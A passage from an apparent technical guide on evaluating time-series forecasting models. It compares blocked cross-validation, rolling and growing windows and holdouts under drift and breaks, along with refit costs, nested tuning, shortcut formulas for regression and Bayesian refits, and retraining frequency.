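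The training mean is an unusually poor forecast for a drifting series. A model that multiplies the previous value by 0.9 and adds a constant picks up nine tenths of any change in level from that value. If the factor stays at 0.9, the model's drift error in real use is roughly 0.003a², about a hundredth of the training mean's, but the blocked cross-validation estimate still includes only a third of that error.

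In this example, the block errors are highest at both ends of the series and lowest in the middle, because only the end blocks require the model to extrapolate. An analyst who sees this pattern across the ten folds should suspect drift and look at the last fold before trusting the average.

### Why a gap does not repair drift

A gap removes training data that depend on the test values, but a series can drift even when its values are independent. If the values vary independently around a rising level, the mixing coefficient is zero at every distance, so a gap has no dependent data to remove. As with the heat pumps, training data from well beyond the gap still contain information that the forecaster could not yet have had.

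In the example, a gap of 24 hours leaves the blocked estimate at 0.103a². Leaving out the whole block on either side of the test block, more than a year each way, raises the estimate to 0.147a², still less than half the true value. It also removes between a ninth and two ninths of the training data. Li concludes that only schemes that test only on later data can deal with this part of the problem.

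### Sudden breaks and recurring cycles

A sudden break gives less regular results than drift. Suppose the level jumps by *a* after 70 per cent of the sample and stays there. The deployed model's training mean is 0.3*a* above the old level, so its forecasts are 0.7*a* too low, which adds 0.49*a*² to its squared error.

Blocked cross-validation gives an estimate of 0.26a². The error is 0.11a² on each of the seven blocks before the break, because a third of their training data come from after it, and 0.60a² on each of the three blocks after the break. The growing window gives 0.47a², which is close to the true figure only because two test blocks with no error from the break happen to offset three with large errors. The 10 per cent holdout gives 0.60a², which is too high because its model is trained on less data from the new level than the deployed model will be.

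These numbers depend on the date of the break. If it came just after the end of the record, every scheme would give an error estimate of zero, but the deployed model would have an error of a². Hewamalage and colleagues also point out that even forward testing grossly underestimates the error when the break lies in the future.

Blocked cross-validation works much better when the level follows a recurring cycle than when it drifts. If the level rises and falls once a year, the record contains about 11 cycles, and the mean of any large training set is close to the average of the cycle, so all the schemes give about the same error. Training on years after the test block does little harm, because the winters in those years resemble the winter in the block as much as past winters will resemble the next one. However, a cycle much longer than the record looks like drift.

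Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studied how this distinction affects the choice of model. Each fold trains on a rolling window and tests on the periods that follow. Averaging the folds equally gives the oldest test period as much influence as the newest. If the process keeps moving away from its past, a longer record adds mostly irrelevant folds to this average, and Baranovski's upper bound on the loss from choosing a poor model rises until it guarantees nothing.

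Giving recent folds more weight reduces the part of the bound that comes from drift but increases the part that comes from noise. If all the weight is on the newest of K folds, the noise part is √K times as large as it is with equal weights.

Baranovski's two applications show when each weighting works better. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education, in 1983. Equal weights were slow to reflect the change. Using only the last fold worked best with large samples and worst with small ones. In sixteen years of flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. Using only the last fold tracked each temporary change, and equal weights did best with at least 250 flights a month. Weights that declined at a preset rate were never the worst option in either application.

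The theory assumes that observations are independent. Autocorrelated hourly losses contain less information than the same number of independent losses, so the noise would be larger than the bound implies, which favours spreading the weight over more folds. Weighting also can't fully correct the estimate in the drift example. With all the weight on its last block, the growing window becomes the 10 per cent holdout and gives 0.25a² instead of 0.30a².

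### What differencing and detrending can repair

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one, so a steady rise becomes a constant average change of a/T per hour. The model forecasts the next change and adds it to the last observed value. Differencing has no parameters to estimate, so the analyst can do it before splitting the series, but each row now depends on a value one hour further back. With 24 lagged changes as inputs, 25 training rows after each test block contain test values, so the gap should be 25 hours instead of 24.

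Differencing is exactly right for a random walk, because it leaves only independent noise. If the series is instead a straight line plus independent noise, differencing removes the drift but doubles the noise variance, because each change contains the noise of two hours. A forecast of the average change is then hardly better than persistence, so it beats the training mean only if the level rises by more than about 1.8σ over the sample.

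Detrending avoids this problem by fitting a line to the training data and modelling the residuals. If the trend is straight, this removes the drift error under every scheme. The line must still be estimated, and the error in that estimate is larger beyond the end of the data than inside them. For independent noise, it adds about 4.6σ²/T to the mean squared error over the next T/10 observations, while the blocked cross-validation estimate includes about 2.7σ²/T. With 100 observations these are 4.6 and 2.7 per cent of the noise variance, and with 100,000 both are negligible.

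A bigger risk is that the trend bends. If heat pumps spread quickly until most homes have them, a line fitted to the years of growth will then overshoot. Most blocks in blocked cross-validation do not test for this, because the line is fitted to data from both before and after the block. Forward-only schemes do, at least for bends that have already happened.

As with scaling, the analyst has to fit the trend separately inside each training set. Smoothers such as moving averages pose a further problem in blocked cross-validation, because the analyst can interpolate the trend across a test block in the middle of the series but has only earlier data to work from when the block is at the end.

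Calendar inputs can handle regular cycles in a similar way, as can subtracting the value from the same hour of the previous day. With daily differencing, each row with 24 lags reaches back 48 hours, so the gap has to grow to match. Differencing also reduces a past jump in level to one unusually large change. It can't repair a break in how demand responds to the weather, because such a break changes the relation between inputs and target, not only the level.

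Gradual changes in that relation are out of reach as well. Schnaubelt derives an approximation for a model with one lag whose true coefficient φ changes over time. Leaving out a small correction for curvature, the model's R² is

φ_test² − (φ_test − φ_train)² − (1 − φ_train²)/n,

where φ_test is the coefficient in the test period, φ_train the coefficient at the middle of the training period and n the number of training observations. The first term is the best score anyone could reach in the test period. The others are the losses from an outdated coefficient and from limited data.

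Suppose the coefficient falls in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.5 over the sample and keeps falling at the same rate. It averages 0.495 over the next tenth of data, so the best possible R² is 0.245. A model trained on the whole series estimates a coefficient of 0.55, which is out of date and lowers the R² by 0.003 to 0.242. The same calculation, applied to each block in turn, gives an R² of about 0.30 for blocked cross-validation, 0.27 for the growing window and 0.25 for the 10 per cent holdout.

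Nearly all of the difference arises because the series used to be easier to forecast. The outdated coefficient accounts for very little, so keeping later data out of the training set would barely improve the blocked estimate. The analyst has to give more weight to recent test periods instead. The same applies if the noise grows. If its variance rises steadily from 1 to 2 over the sample, ten equal blocks give an average of 1.5, the last tenth alone gives 1.95, and the next tenth will have 2.05.

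Schnaubelt's formula also shows when a shorter training window is worth using. With 100,000 hours, training on only the last half reduces the loss due to the outdated coefficient from 0.0030 to 0.0009 and adds less than 0.00001 of estimation error. With 200 observations, halving the window raises the estimation error from 0.0035 to 0.0072, and the model does better when trained on the whole series.

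## Counting the refits and their cost

Each split of a validation scheme normally needs its own fit, so computing time depends on the scheme. A holdout takes one fit and blocked cross-validation takes K. Growing and rolling windows take one fit for each origin at which the analyst refits the model. Racine's exhaustive hv-block scheme takes T − 2v fits, one for each position of its test block.

The number of refits grows fastest when the analyst tests on every possible set of p observations. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) states that this can be intractable even for small p. The hourly series contains about five billion pairs of hours, so p = 2 would take about 9,500 years at a minute per fit. According to the same survey, Geisser introduced K-fold cross-validation in 1975 as an alternative that needs less computation than leave-one-out, which takes T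 fits.

Combinatorial purged cross-validation, another of López de Prado's methods, tests on every possible set of whole blocks instead. The analyst cuts the series into N blocks, holds out k of them at a time and purges the training rows near each held-out block. The number of splits is "N choose k",

N! / (k! (N − k)!),

which is 45 for two blocks out of ten. Each block is in nine of the 45 test sets, once with each other block, so the splits yield nine complete sets of forecasts for the series. Li sees the main benefit in getting a distribution of error estimates instead of a single number, at the price of smaller training sets and more computation. All nine sets forecast the same 100,000 hours, though, so their spread says little about how much a new period might differ. The count also rises steeply with N and k. Ten test blocks out of 20 would take 184,756 fits.

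By default, skfolio's *CombinatorialPurgedCV*, a Python tool, tests on eight blocks out of ten. This also gives 45 splits, since choosing eight blocks for testing is the same as choosing two for training. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used this setting to evaluate a portfolio-building method and obtained 36 complete sets of forecasts. But each model trains on only a fifth of the series. On the flexible model's learning curve from the first section, training on so little data overstates the target loss by 7.4 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent when two blocks are held out.

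### From fits to minutes

The time for a fit depends on the size of its training set. Suppose that fitting n points takes time proportional to n^q. A fit on n of the T observations then costs (n/T)^q full fits, where a full fit is one on the whole series, and the cost of a scheme is the sum over its splits. For blocked cross-validation this gives

K((K − 1)/K)^q.

With K = 10, the refits take as much computation as 9 full fits for q = 1, 8.1 for q = 2 and 7.3 for q = 3. For large K, the total is close to K − q full fits, so the exponent q makes little difference. With few folds, q can matter a great deal. For example, two folds with q = 3 take only a quarter of the computation of one full fit.

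*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists approximate computing times for common models. For a neural network of fixed design, each pass over the training data takes time proportional to n. A random forest takes roughly n log n, so ten folds on the hourly series take as long as 8.9 full fits. A kernel support vector machine, which compares training rows in pairs, often takes between n² and n³. A nearest-neighbour model needs almost no fitting, but a simple version searches the whole training set for every forecast, so nearly all its computing time is spent on testing.

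The table applies the formula to the hourly series, where a full fit takes one minute. It leaves out the few rows lost to gaps and the final fit of the deployed model.

| Scheme | Fits | Average training hours | Time if q = 1 | Time if q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, last 20 per cent | 1 | 80,000 | 0.8 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Rolling window of 50,000 hours, ten test blocks over the last half | 10 | 50,000 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
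| Growing window, ten test blocks over the last half | 10 | 72,500 | 7.25 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Blocked cross-validation, K = 10 | 10 | 90,000 | 9 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Combinatorial, eight of ten blocks tested | 45 | 20,000 | 9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Combinatorial, two of ten blocks tested | 45 | 80,000 | 36 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Growing window, refit every hour over the last half | 50,000 | 75,000 | 26 days | 20 days |
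| Exhaustive hv-block, v = 5,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 56 days | 51 days |

Blocked cross-validation takes slightly longer than a growing window with the same number of fits, but it tests twice as many hours. The last two schemes take weeks to run fits that barely differ. Moving the origin forward an hour adds one row to a training set of 50,000 or more, which hardly changes most models. Refitting once a day instead of once an hour cuts the 26 days to 26 hours.

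Exhaustive hv-block also makes far more forecasts. Its 90,000 test blocks contain 10,001 hours each, for a total of 900 million forecasts, while blocked cross-validation makes 100,000. At a tenth of a millisecond per forecast, forecasting takes 25 hours with exhaustive hv-block and ten seconds with blocked cross-validation.

### Tuning multiplies the bill

Most models have settings that the analyst chooses before fitting, such as the number of lags or the strength of a penalty. Comparing 50 combinations of these settings with ten blocks takes 500 fits, or 7.5 hours if q = 1. The same comparison takes 40 minutes with the 20 per cent holdout.

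The lowest of 50 noisy estimates is likely to be too low. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the search inside each training set. The analyst holds out an outer block, compares the configurations by K-fold cross-validation on the remaining data, refits the winner on all of those data and tests it on the outer block. This takes

K_outer(K_inner × C + 1)

fits for C configurations. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 50 configurations, the total is 2,510. The inner fits use 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the series, so they take 1,800 minutes, and the ten outer refits take nine more. The whole procedure takes about 30 hours, four times as long as the 500 fits without nesting.

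Grids of settings get large quickly. Baygin and colleagues give the example of five settings with four values each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations and 51,210 fits. Those fits would take almost 26 days on the hourly series. Using three inner folds instead of five reduces the number of fits by 40 per cent, to 30,730, and halves the time, because each inner fit also uses less data.

Li recommends choosing the configuration in an inner layer, which may be K-fold with gaps, and confirming the result on later data not used to choose it. With five folds on the first 90,000 hours and a final test on the last 10,000, this takes 251 fits and about three hours. This procedure runs only the last of the ten outer rounds, so it needs a tenth of the computation of full nesting. However, the reported error comes from a single period of less than 14 months.

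Nesting matters most on short series. If the errors are independent and normal, the average squared error over 100,000 hours has a standard deviation of about 0.45 per cent of the noise variance. By Li's formula from the first section, the best of 50 equally good configurations can look better than it is by up to about 1.3 per cent. With 500 observations, the figure is 18 per cent. Both figures are upper limits because the configurations share their test hours. Baygin and colleagues likewise consider nesting worth the extra refits when the data set is small or the search is extensive. They say it adds less when the model is already chosen and there is a large untouched test set.

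Bates and colleagues use "nested cross-validation" to mean a different method, which computes more reliable confidence intervals for the error. It fits a model with each fold left out and with each pair of folds left out, which takes K(K + 1)/2 fits per round, and repeats this for L rounds with new random folds. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) gives a total of 3,000 fits for five folds and the suggested L = 200. Ten folds would require 11,000 fits, or more than six days on the hourly series. Contiguous blocks aren't assigned at random, so the natural version would be a single round of 55 fits, or 45 minutes, unless the analyst also moves the cuts.

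### Memory, parallel fits and start-up time

For a regression on lagged values, memory is rarely a problem. The table of 99,976 rows with 24 inputs and a target takes up about 20 megabytes at eight bytes per number, so even ten copies fit in a laptop's memory. A kernel support vector machine needs much more, because the number of pairs of rows grows with the square of the number of rows. Storing a value for each pair among 90,000 training rows takes about 65 gigabytes, and running ten folds at once would take about 650 gigabytes.

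The folds don't depend on one another, so the analyst can fit them at the same time on different processors. With ten processors, blocked cross-validation on the hourly series finishes in 0.9 minutes instead of nine. The total computing work stays the same, and so does the bill if the analyst rents processors by the minute.

Baygin and colleagues note that eight processors rarely make the work eight times faster, because of overhead and unequal jobs. The speedup can also fall when the folds don't divide evenly among the processors. Ten equal folds on eight processors need two rounds, since two folds have to wait, and take 1.8 minutes, which is only five times as fast as one processor. Tuning 50 configurations gives 500 fits to distribute, so the loss from uneven division nearly disappears. Running folds in parallel also gains little if the software already uses every processor for a single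 fit.

Part of the time for a fit may not depend on the amount of data. Loading libraries and setting up a neural network can take as long for 20,000 rows as for 90,000. Suppose that start-up takes a fixed 20 seconds of the full minute. Blocked cross-validation then takes 9.3 minutes instead of 9, but the combinatorial scheme with eight test blocks takes 21 minutes instead of 9, because it repeats the start-up 45 times for small training sets. Running all the splits in one session avoids some of this repetition. Building the lag table only once also helps, and is safe because lag embedding estimates nothing from the data. Repeating the scaling in every fold takes almost no time.

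### Many series

If a power company forecasts demand for 1,000 towns with a separate model for each, all these times are multiplied by 1,000. The 20 per cent holdout takes 13 hours, blocked cross-validation with K = 10 takes more than six days, and refitting every hour over the last half takes 71 years. The models for different towns can be fitted in parallel, as the folds can, but the company still has to pay for the processors.

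A global model, which learns from all the series at once, replaces the thousand fits per split with one larger fit. If fitting time grows in proportion to the total number of rows, this saves no time except that start-up happens only once per split. The analyst can also refit less often. *The cost of ensembling* varies the time between refits of daily retail models from 7 to 364 days, so the number of fits over a 364-day test period ranges from 52 to one. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that accuracy stayed stable even with far fewer refits, which suggests that refitting at every origin often wastes most of an evaluation's computing time.

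### How many folds to use

Increasing K gives each model more training data but requires more fits. The table shows the effect on the hourly series, again with q = 1 and the flexible model's learning curve.

| K | Share of the series used for training | Time | Amount by which the estimate exceeds the target of 1.063 | Test hours followed by training data within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 minute | 0.0262 | 24 |
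| 5 | 80% | 4 minutes | 0.0075 | 96 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 minutes | 0.0034 | 216 |
| 20 | 95% | 19 minutes | 0.0016 | 456 |
| 100 | 99% | 99 minutes | 0.0003 | 2,376 |

Beyond ten folds, doubling K roughly halves the excess and doubles the running time. Using 100 folds takes eleven times as long as using 10. It also puts eleven times as many test hours near the edge of a block, because there are 99 borders instead of nine. The estimate falls by 0.003, but its standard error is about 0.005 if the hourly losses are independent and larger if they are correlated, so the improvement would be hard to notice.

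Adding folds reduces the standard error only slightly. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations with 250 independent observations, the variance of the estimate fell by 15 per cent between two folds and ten, but only by another 1 per cent between ten folds and leave-one-out, which uses 250 folds. With 500 observations, the reduction from ten folds to leave-one-out was half a per cent.

Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten folds for classification with independent rows, and the table shows no reason to avoid that range for a long series. More folds help when the learning curve is still steep at the full length of the series and each fit is fast. If the same curve held for a series of 200 observations, ten folds would overstate the target by 3.2 per cent and 100 folds by 0.3 per cent. At the same speed per row, 100 fits would take only 12 seconds.

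Dependence limits this gain on short series. With 100 folds, each test block has two observations, so the analyst needs a gap to separate them from the training data. A gap of 24 on each side leaves 150 of the 200 observations for training, against 132 with ten folds. The estimate is 9 per cent too high instead of 14, and most of the remaining excess comes from the gap, which adding folds cannot remove.

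### The case for repeating the splits

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, argue that researchers stop too early. They studied repeated random splits of independent data. For each number of splits, they asked how many times more test data a single split would need to give an equally precise estimate. A common approximation for the variance of the average over K splits, relative to one split, is

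t + (1 − t)/K,

where t is the share of the data used for testing. With t = 0.2, this is 0.36 for five splits and 0.24 for 20, and it never falls below 0.2, so repeated splitting could never be worth more than five times the test data. In experiments on medical images and text, however, 20 splits were worth up to about 11 times the test data. In simulations with 200 splits, the figure ranged from about 5 for ridge regression to 15 for a more flexible method.

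Blocked cross-validation already provides part of that gain, because it tests every observation once, while a single 20 per cent split tests only a fifth of them. The rest comes from testing the same observations again with differently trained models, which averages out random differences between fits. A linear model fitted to 90,000 hours would benefit little, because its forecasts for most hours would be almost the same if the analyst moved the cuts and ran the ten folds again. A neural network that depends on its random starting weights would probably benefit more. For such a model, a second pass with shifted blocks is likely to be a better use of ten more fits than going from ten folds to 20.

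### When one split is enough

With enough data, the analyst may not need cross-validation at all. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, advises setting aside part of a large sample as a test set, which also allows much simpler statistics, and resampling only when the sample is too small to spare any data. The test he recommends for comparing two classifiers depends on how much computation they require. If each can be run only once, a test on a single split is the only acceptable one of the five he studied. If ten runs are practical, he recommends five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, which is slightly better at detecting real differences.

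For the hourly series, the 20 per cent holdout has 20,000 test hours. If the errors are independent and normal, the standard error of the holdout estimate is about 1 per cent of the expected loss, compared with 0.45 per cent for blocked cross-validation. An analyst who only wants to know whether the error is nearer 50 megawatts or 60 can use the holdout alone and save eight minutes. If the model takes a day to fit, the holdout saves more than a week.

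But Dietterich assumes that the observations are independent draws, and a time series can be long without containing many independent periods. If the town's meters recorded demand every minute, 11 years would give six million observations. The holdout, the last 20 per cent, would have 1.2 million, and a standard error that treated them as independent would be tiny. But the holdout would still cover little more than two years, with two or three winters, as it does with hourly data. The number of seasons and unusual events in the test period is a better guide than the number of rows to whether one split is enough.

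### How researchers economise

Studies that compare validation schemes have to run each one many times. To limit computation, Schnaubelt moved the forecast origin by whole blocks instead of single observations and also built the growing window from blocks. His main simulations used ten splits for every scheme except two simple holdouts, so that the schemes needed roughly similar amounts of computation.

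Each simulated series took 62 fits for the eight schemes and one more for the true error. With 1,000 series, that came to 63,000 fits for each combination of process and model. Each series had 8,000 observations available for validation. Moving the forecast origin one step at a time over the last half of them would have added 4,000 fits per series, or four million for each combination.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) instead skipped hyperparameter tuning, because it required a lot of computation and was expected to bring little benefit. This is reasonable for a study of how often to retrain, but the results then apply to models with default or preset settings.

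To speed up the computations, Cerqueira and colleagues cut each of their 174 real series to at most 4,000 observations. The longest had 23,741. Two of the schemes they compared refit after every observation, so the number of fits increases with the length of the series. If the training set also grows, the computation with q = 1 is proportional to T², and the cut reduced it by a factor of about 35 on the longest series. Their results therefore come from series no more than a twenty-fifth as long as the hourly one.

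## Getting the estimate with fewer fits

Shortening the series saves computing time but leaves less data to test on. Forecasters can often keep the whole series and run fewer fits instead. For some models, they can calculate the result of a refit from an existing fit. Some forecasters refit only once a month, so their evaluation need not refit more often. Others use a model that someone else has already trained.

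### Subtracting a block from a regression

Linear regression by least squares chooses the coefficients β that solve

XᵀX β = Xᵀy,

where X is the lag table with one row per target and y is the column of targets. Each entry of XᵀX is a sum over all rows of one input times another, and each entry of Xᵀy is a sum of one input times the target. These sums are called cross-products. A sum over all rows is also the sum of its K block totals, so the analyst can remove block k by subtraction:

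(XᵀX − X_kᵀX_k) β₋ₖ = Xᵀy − X_kᵀy_k.

The solution β₋ₖ exactly matches the coefficients from a refit without block k. If there is a gap, the analyst also subtracts the cross-products of the gap's rows.

With one input x and no intercept, the slope is Σxy/Σx². Across the three blocks in the table, Σxy totals 48 and Σx² totals 60, so the slope on all the data is 0.8.

| Block | Σx² | Σxy | Slope without this block |
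|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 40/50 = 0.800 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 29/40 = 0.725 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | 27/30 = 0.900 |

Nearly all the work is in forming the cross-products. With 24 lags and an intercept, the hourly series needs 99,976 × 25² multiplications, or about 62 million. Solving the 25 equations takes at most about 25³, or 16,000. Ten folds therefore add only about 0.25 per cent to the cost of one fit, whereas ten separate fits would cost nine times as much as one. The squared errors on the test block also follow from the cross-products, because their sum is

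y_kᵀy_k − 2β₋ₖᵀX_kᵀy_k + β₋ₖᵀX_kᵀX_kβ₋ₖ,

so the analyst doesn't even have to compute the individual forecasts.

A computer that does a billion multiplications a second fits this regression in about 0.06 seconds, so a shortcut is unnecessary for ten folds. The running example uses a heavier model that takes a minute to fit. The shortcut is useful for schemes with thousands of splits. With h-block cross-validation, which tests one observation at a time, separate fits would take about 1.7 hours. Moving the omitted window forward by one hour only adds one row and drops another, so with subtraction the whole run takes about two seconds. Racine showed in 1997 that h-block cross-validation for least squares can be computed in order T operations instead of T², with numerically identical results. Subtraction also makes the exhaustive hv-block scheme practical, including its 900 million forecasts.

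Subtraction also gives the mean and standard deviation needed to scale each training set, because both are computed from sums and sums of squares. *Fast Partition-Based Cross-Validation With Centering and Scaling for XᵀX and XᵀY* (2024) builds this into the method and proves that all the folds together take time and memory of the same order as a single fold.

Rounding can be a problem when the series has a large mean, because subtracting one large sum from another loses digits. Subtracting a constant, such as 500 megawatts, from every value beforehand avoids most of this. In a regression with an intercept, this only shifts the forecasts by the same constant.

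### The same result from the residuals

There is an equivalent formula that uses the residuals of the full fit. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is called the hat matrix. Let e_k be the residuals on block k in the full fit and H_kk the part of H that links the block's targets to its own fitted values. The errors on the block when the model is fitted without it are

e₋ₖ = (I − H_kk)⁻¹ e_k,

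where I is the identity matrix.

The formula follows from replacing the targets in block k with the forecasts of the model fitted without that block. A full fit to the altered data returns the same forecasts, because that model already fits the added rows perfectly. The altered targets differ from the real ones by −e₋ₖ, so the full fit's values in the block change by −H_kk e₋ₖ. This gives e₋ₖ = e_k + H_kk e₋ₖ, which rearranges to the formula.

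For a single observation, the formula becomes e/(1 − h), where h is the observation's leverage, its diagonal entry in H. Suppose one row in the example above has x = 3 and y = 4.1. The full fit forecasts 2.4, which leaves a residual of 1.7. The leverage is 9/60 = 0.15, so the error without this row is 1.7/0.85 = 2. Refitting without the row gives the same error, because the slope falls to 35.7/51 = 0.7 and the forecast to 2.1.

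The residual formula is convenient only for short test blocks. For a block of 10,000 hours, H_kk has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes, while the subtraction formula only requires solving 25 equations.

### Which models qualify

The residual formula works for any model whose forecasts are fixed weighted sums of the training targets, provided that adding a row the model already fits perfectly leaves the fit unchanged. Ordinary regression on lags meets both conditions, as does penalised regression with a squared loss and a fixed quadratic penalty, the case used in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) gives a faster version for ridge regression, where analysts typically have to compare many penalties.

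*Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) derives similar formulas for Gaussian processes, which forecast from assumed correlations between points. The formulas take the covariance matrix as given. If the analyst estimated its parameters on the whole series, the test block has influenced them. The matrix would take up 80 gigabytes for 100,000 observations, so the method suits shorter series.

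Tree ensembles, neural networks and ARIMA models with a moving-average part don't qualify. Neither does the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to zero, because which coefficients are non-zero depends on the targets. Baygin and colleagues add that these identities don't account for feature selection. If the analyst picks the inputs once on the whole series and then applies the shortcut, the result is exact for those inputs, but the selection has already used the test data.

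Choosing the number of lags inside each fold is an exception that requires little computation. If every candidate uses the same rows, the table of cross-products for 24 lags already includes those for three, so the analyst can compare all the candidates without going back to the data.

### Reweighting a Bayesian fit

A Bayesian fit produces a few thousand sets of parameter values, called posterior draws, instead of one. Values that agree well with the data and the prior assumptions appear more often among the draws. Generating the draws usually takes a long simulation, which makes each refit slow, but computing forecasts from existing draws is quick.

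Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, used this difference to speed up rolling-origin evaluation with a growing window. Instead of refitting each time the origin moves forward, they give each draw a weight that reflects how well it predicted the observations added since the last fit. For draw s, last fit i* and current origin i, the raw weight is

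r_s = p(y_{i*+1} | past, θ_s) × … × p(y_i | past, θ_s),

the product of the probability densities that the draw gave to each new observation. The forecast for the next observation is the weighted average over all the draws.

Suppose a model with one lag and a noise variance of 1 has only two posterior draws, one that multiplies the last value by 0.9 and one that multiplies it by 0.8. The last value was 10, so the forecasts are 9 and 8. If the new value is 9.5, its density is 2.7 times as high under the first draw, and the weights become 73 and 27 per cent. A refit would move the posterior in the same direction.

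Reweighting stops working when a few draws carry nearly all the weight, because the average then depends on only a handful of parameter sets. Pareto smoothing makes the average more stable by replacing the largest weights with values from a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to them. The fitted distribution's shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. Bürkner and colleagues refit the model when k exceeds 0.7 and continue with draws from the new fit.

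The method was tested on the water level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972, modelled with four lags, and on the date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto over about 1,200 years, modelled with a smooth curve. The score is the sum of the model's log densities at the observed values, so higher is better.

| Series | Steps ahead | Exact score | Approximate score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Huron | 1 | −93.48 | −93.62 | −88.9 |
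| Lake Huron | 4 | −411.41 | −412.78 | – |
| Kyoto | 1 | −2,345.7 | −2,344.9 | −2,340.3 |
| Kyoto | 4 | −9,348.3 | −9,345.5 | – |

The approximation needed three refits for 78 one-step predictions on the Lake Huron data and six for 727 on the Kyoto data. Its error was small compared with that of leave-one-out, which overstates the score because it trains on later data. For Lake Huron, the approximation was off by 0.14, while leave-one-out overstated the score by 4.6.

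Bürkner and colleagues also simulated series of 200 observations from six models, with 100 series for each setting. In every setting, they refitted at no more than 3 per cent of the observations on average, and thresholds for k between 0.5 and 0.7 gave equally accurate results. In their experiments the method cut computing time by a factor of roughly 25 to 100. They always fitted the model that had generated the data, so the simulations don't show how often a poor model would need refitting.

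Refits should become rarer as the series grows, because each new observation changes the posterior less. The Lake Huron series needed about one refit each time the training data grew by 70 per cent, and the Kyoto series needed about one for each 40 per cent of growth. At those rates, moving through the last half of the hourly series would take one or two refits instead of 50,000. A model with many more parameters or a series with a sudden break would probably need more refits.

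Blocked cross-validation would have to use the weights in the opposite direction, to remove observations from a fit to the whole series. This is harder because the posterior from less data is wider, and the existing draws may not cover its tails. When Bürkner and colleagues moved the forecast origin backwards from the full series, they had to refit at up to 18 per cent of the observations. The method is least promising for models with a separate unobserved state for every hour, because removing a block of observations leaves the states in that block almost undetermined.

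Reweighting can also save fewer fits with ten blocks than with thousands of origins. The analyst can run the ten exact fits in parallel, as well as the simulation runs within each fit. The reweighting method must go through the series in order, because each check of k depends on where the last refit was. It can therefore take longer than running every exact fit in parallel, even though it uses far less computation.

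### Refitting less often than forecasting

In a rolling-origin evaluation, the model can keep its parameters for a month and still receive each new value as an input. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they are refitted less often. He used 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition and 15,053 weekly series of online sales from the VN1 competition. Ten global models forecast 28 days or 13 weeks ahead over a test period of a year. The time between refits ranged from one week to the whole year.

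Refitting less often barely affected the accuracy of point forecasts. Their error stayed practically the same on the daily data and often fell on the weekly data, and even with no refit all year, accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent. CatBoost, one of the ten models, was less steady than the others. Forecasts of the whole range of possible sales were more sensitive. On the daily data, their error rose steadily with the time between refits, though by no more than about 5 or 6 per cent.

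Refitting monthly instead of weekly reduced the number of fits from 52 to 13, and often reduced computing time by the same 75 per cent. Fitting only once reduced the number of fits by 98 per cent, but computing time by about 90 per cent. Zanotti's timings include the time spent forecasting, which less frequent refitting doesn't reduce. For the neural networks on daily data, the saving levelled off at around 50 per cent.

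A later study by Zanotti, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, added 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, covering finance, industry and other fields. The global models again lost less than 5 per cent of their point accuracy. Their forecasts for a given date also changed less from one origin to the next, which helps anyone who plans orders or staffing around them.

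The study also included exponential smoothing fitted to each series separately, and those forecasts got steadily less accurate as refits became less frequent. That result is closer to the running example, where the model is also fitted to a single series. But Zanotti updated each model either completely or not at all, so exponential smoothing may have lost accuracy partly because its level was outdated. A forecaster can update the level every hour without refitting the model. A regression on 24 lags always uses the latest values, and after 11 years of data, one more month changes its coefficients very little.

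The evaluation should refit the model as often as the deployed system will. In the earlier example of a drifting level, a training mean fitted once has an average drift error of 0.303a² over the next tenth of the data, compared with 0.276a² if it is refitted every hour. Someone who evaluates with hourly refits but deploys a model that stays fixed for over a year will underestimate the drift error by 9 per cent. Matching the schedule usually saves time too. Evaluating the growing window over the last half of the hourly series takes 70 fits and about 52 minutes with monthly refits, but 26 days with hourly refits.

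Blocked cross-validation can't show how often to refit, because most of its models train on data from both sides of the test block. Choosing a refit interval requires comparing several intervals with a moving origin. Zanotti suggests refitting only when the forecast error passes a threshold, and that rule would also have to be part of the evaluation.

### Warm starts

An analyst can also shorten each refit with a warm start. Fitting a neural network usually starts from random parameter values and improves them in many small steps. A warm start instead begins from the parameters of an earlier fit, which are often close to the new solution.

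In rolling-origin evaluation, starting each fit from the previous origin's parameters (a warm start) is safe if the origin moves forward, because those parameters were trained only on data that precede the new test block. The warm start also makes the evaluation more realistic if the deployed system will continue from its old parameters.

In blocked cross-validation, starting a model from another model's fitted parameters can leak the test block. For example, the model tested on block 3 was trained on block 4, so using its parameters to start the model that will be tested on block 4 gives that model information about its test data. The same is true of parameters from any other fold's model, or from a model fitted to the whole series.

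How much of the leak survives depends on how far the new fit proceeds. For a squared loss and a single parameter, gradient descent, the basic method of taking such steps, gives after m steps

θ_m = θ_new + c^m (θ_start − θ_new),

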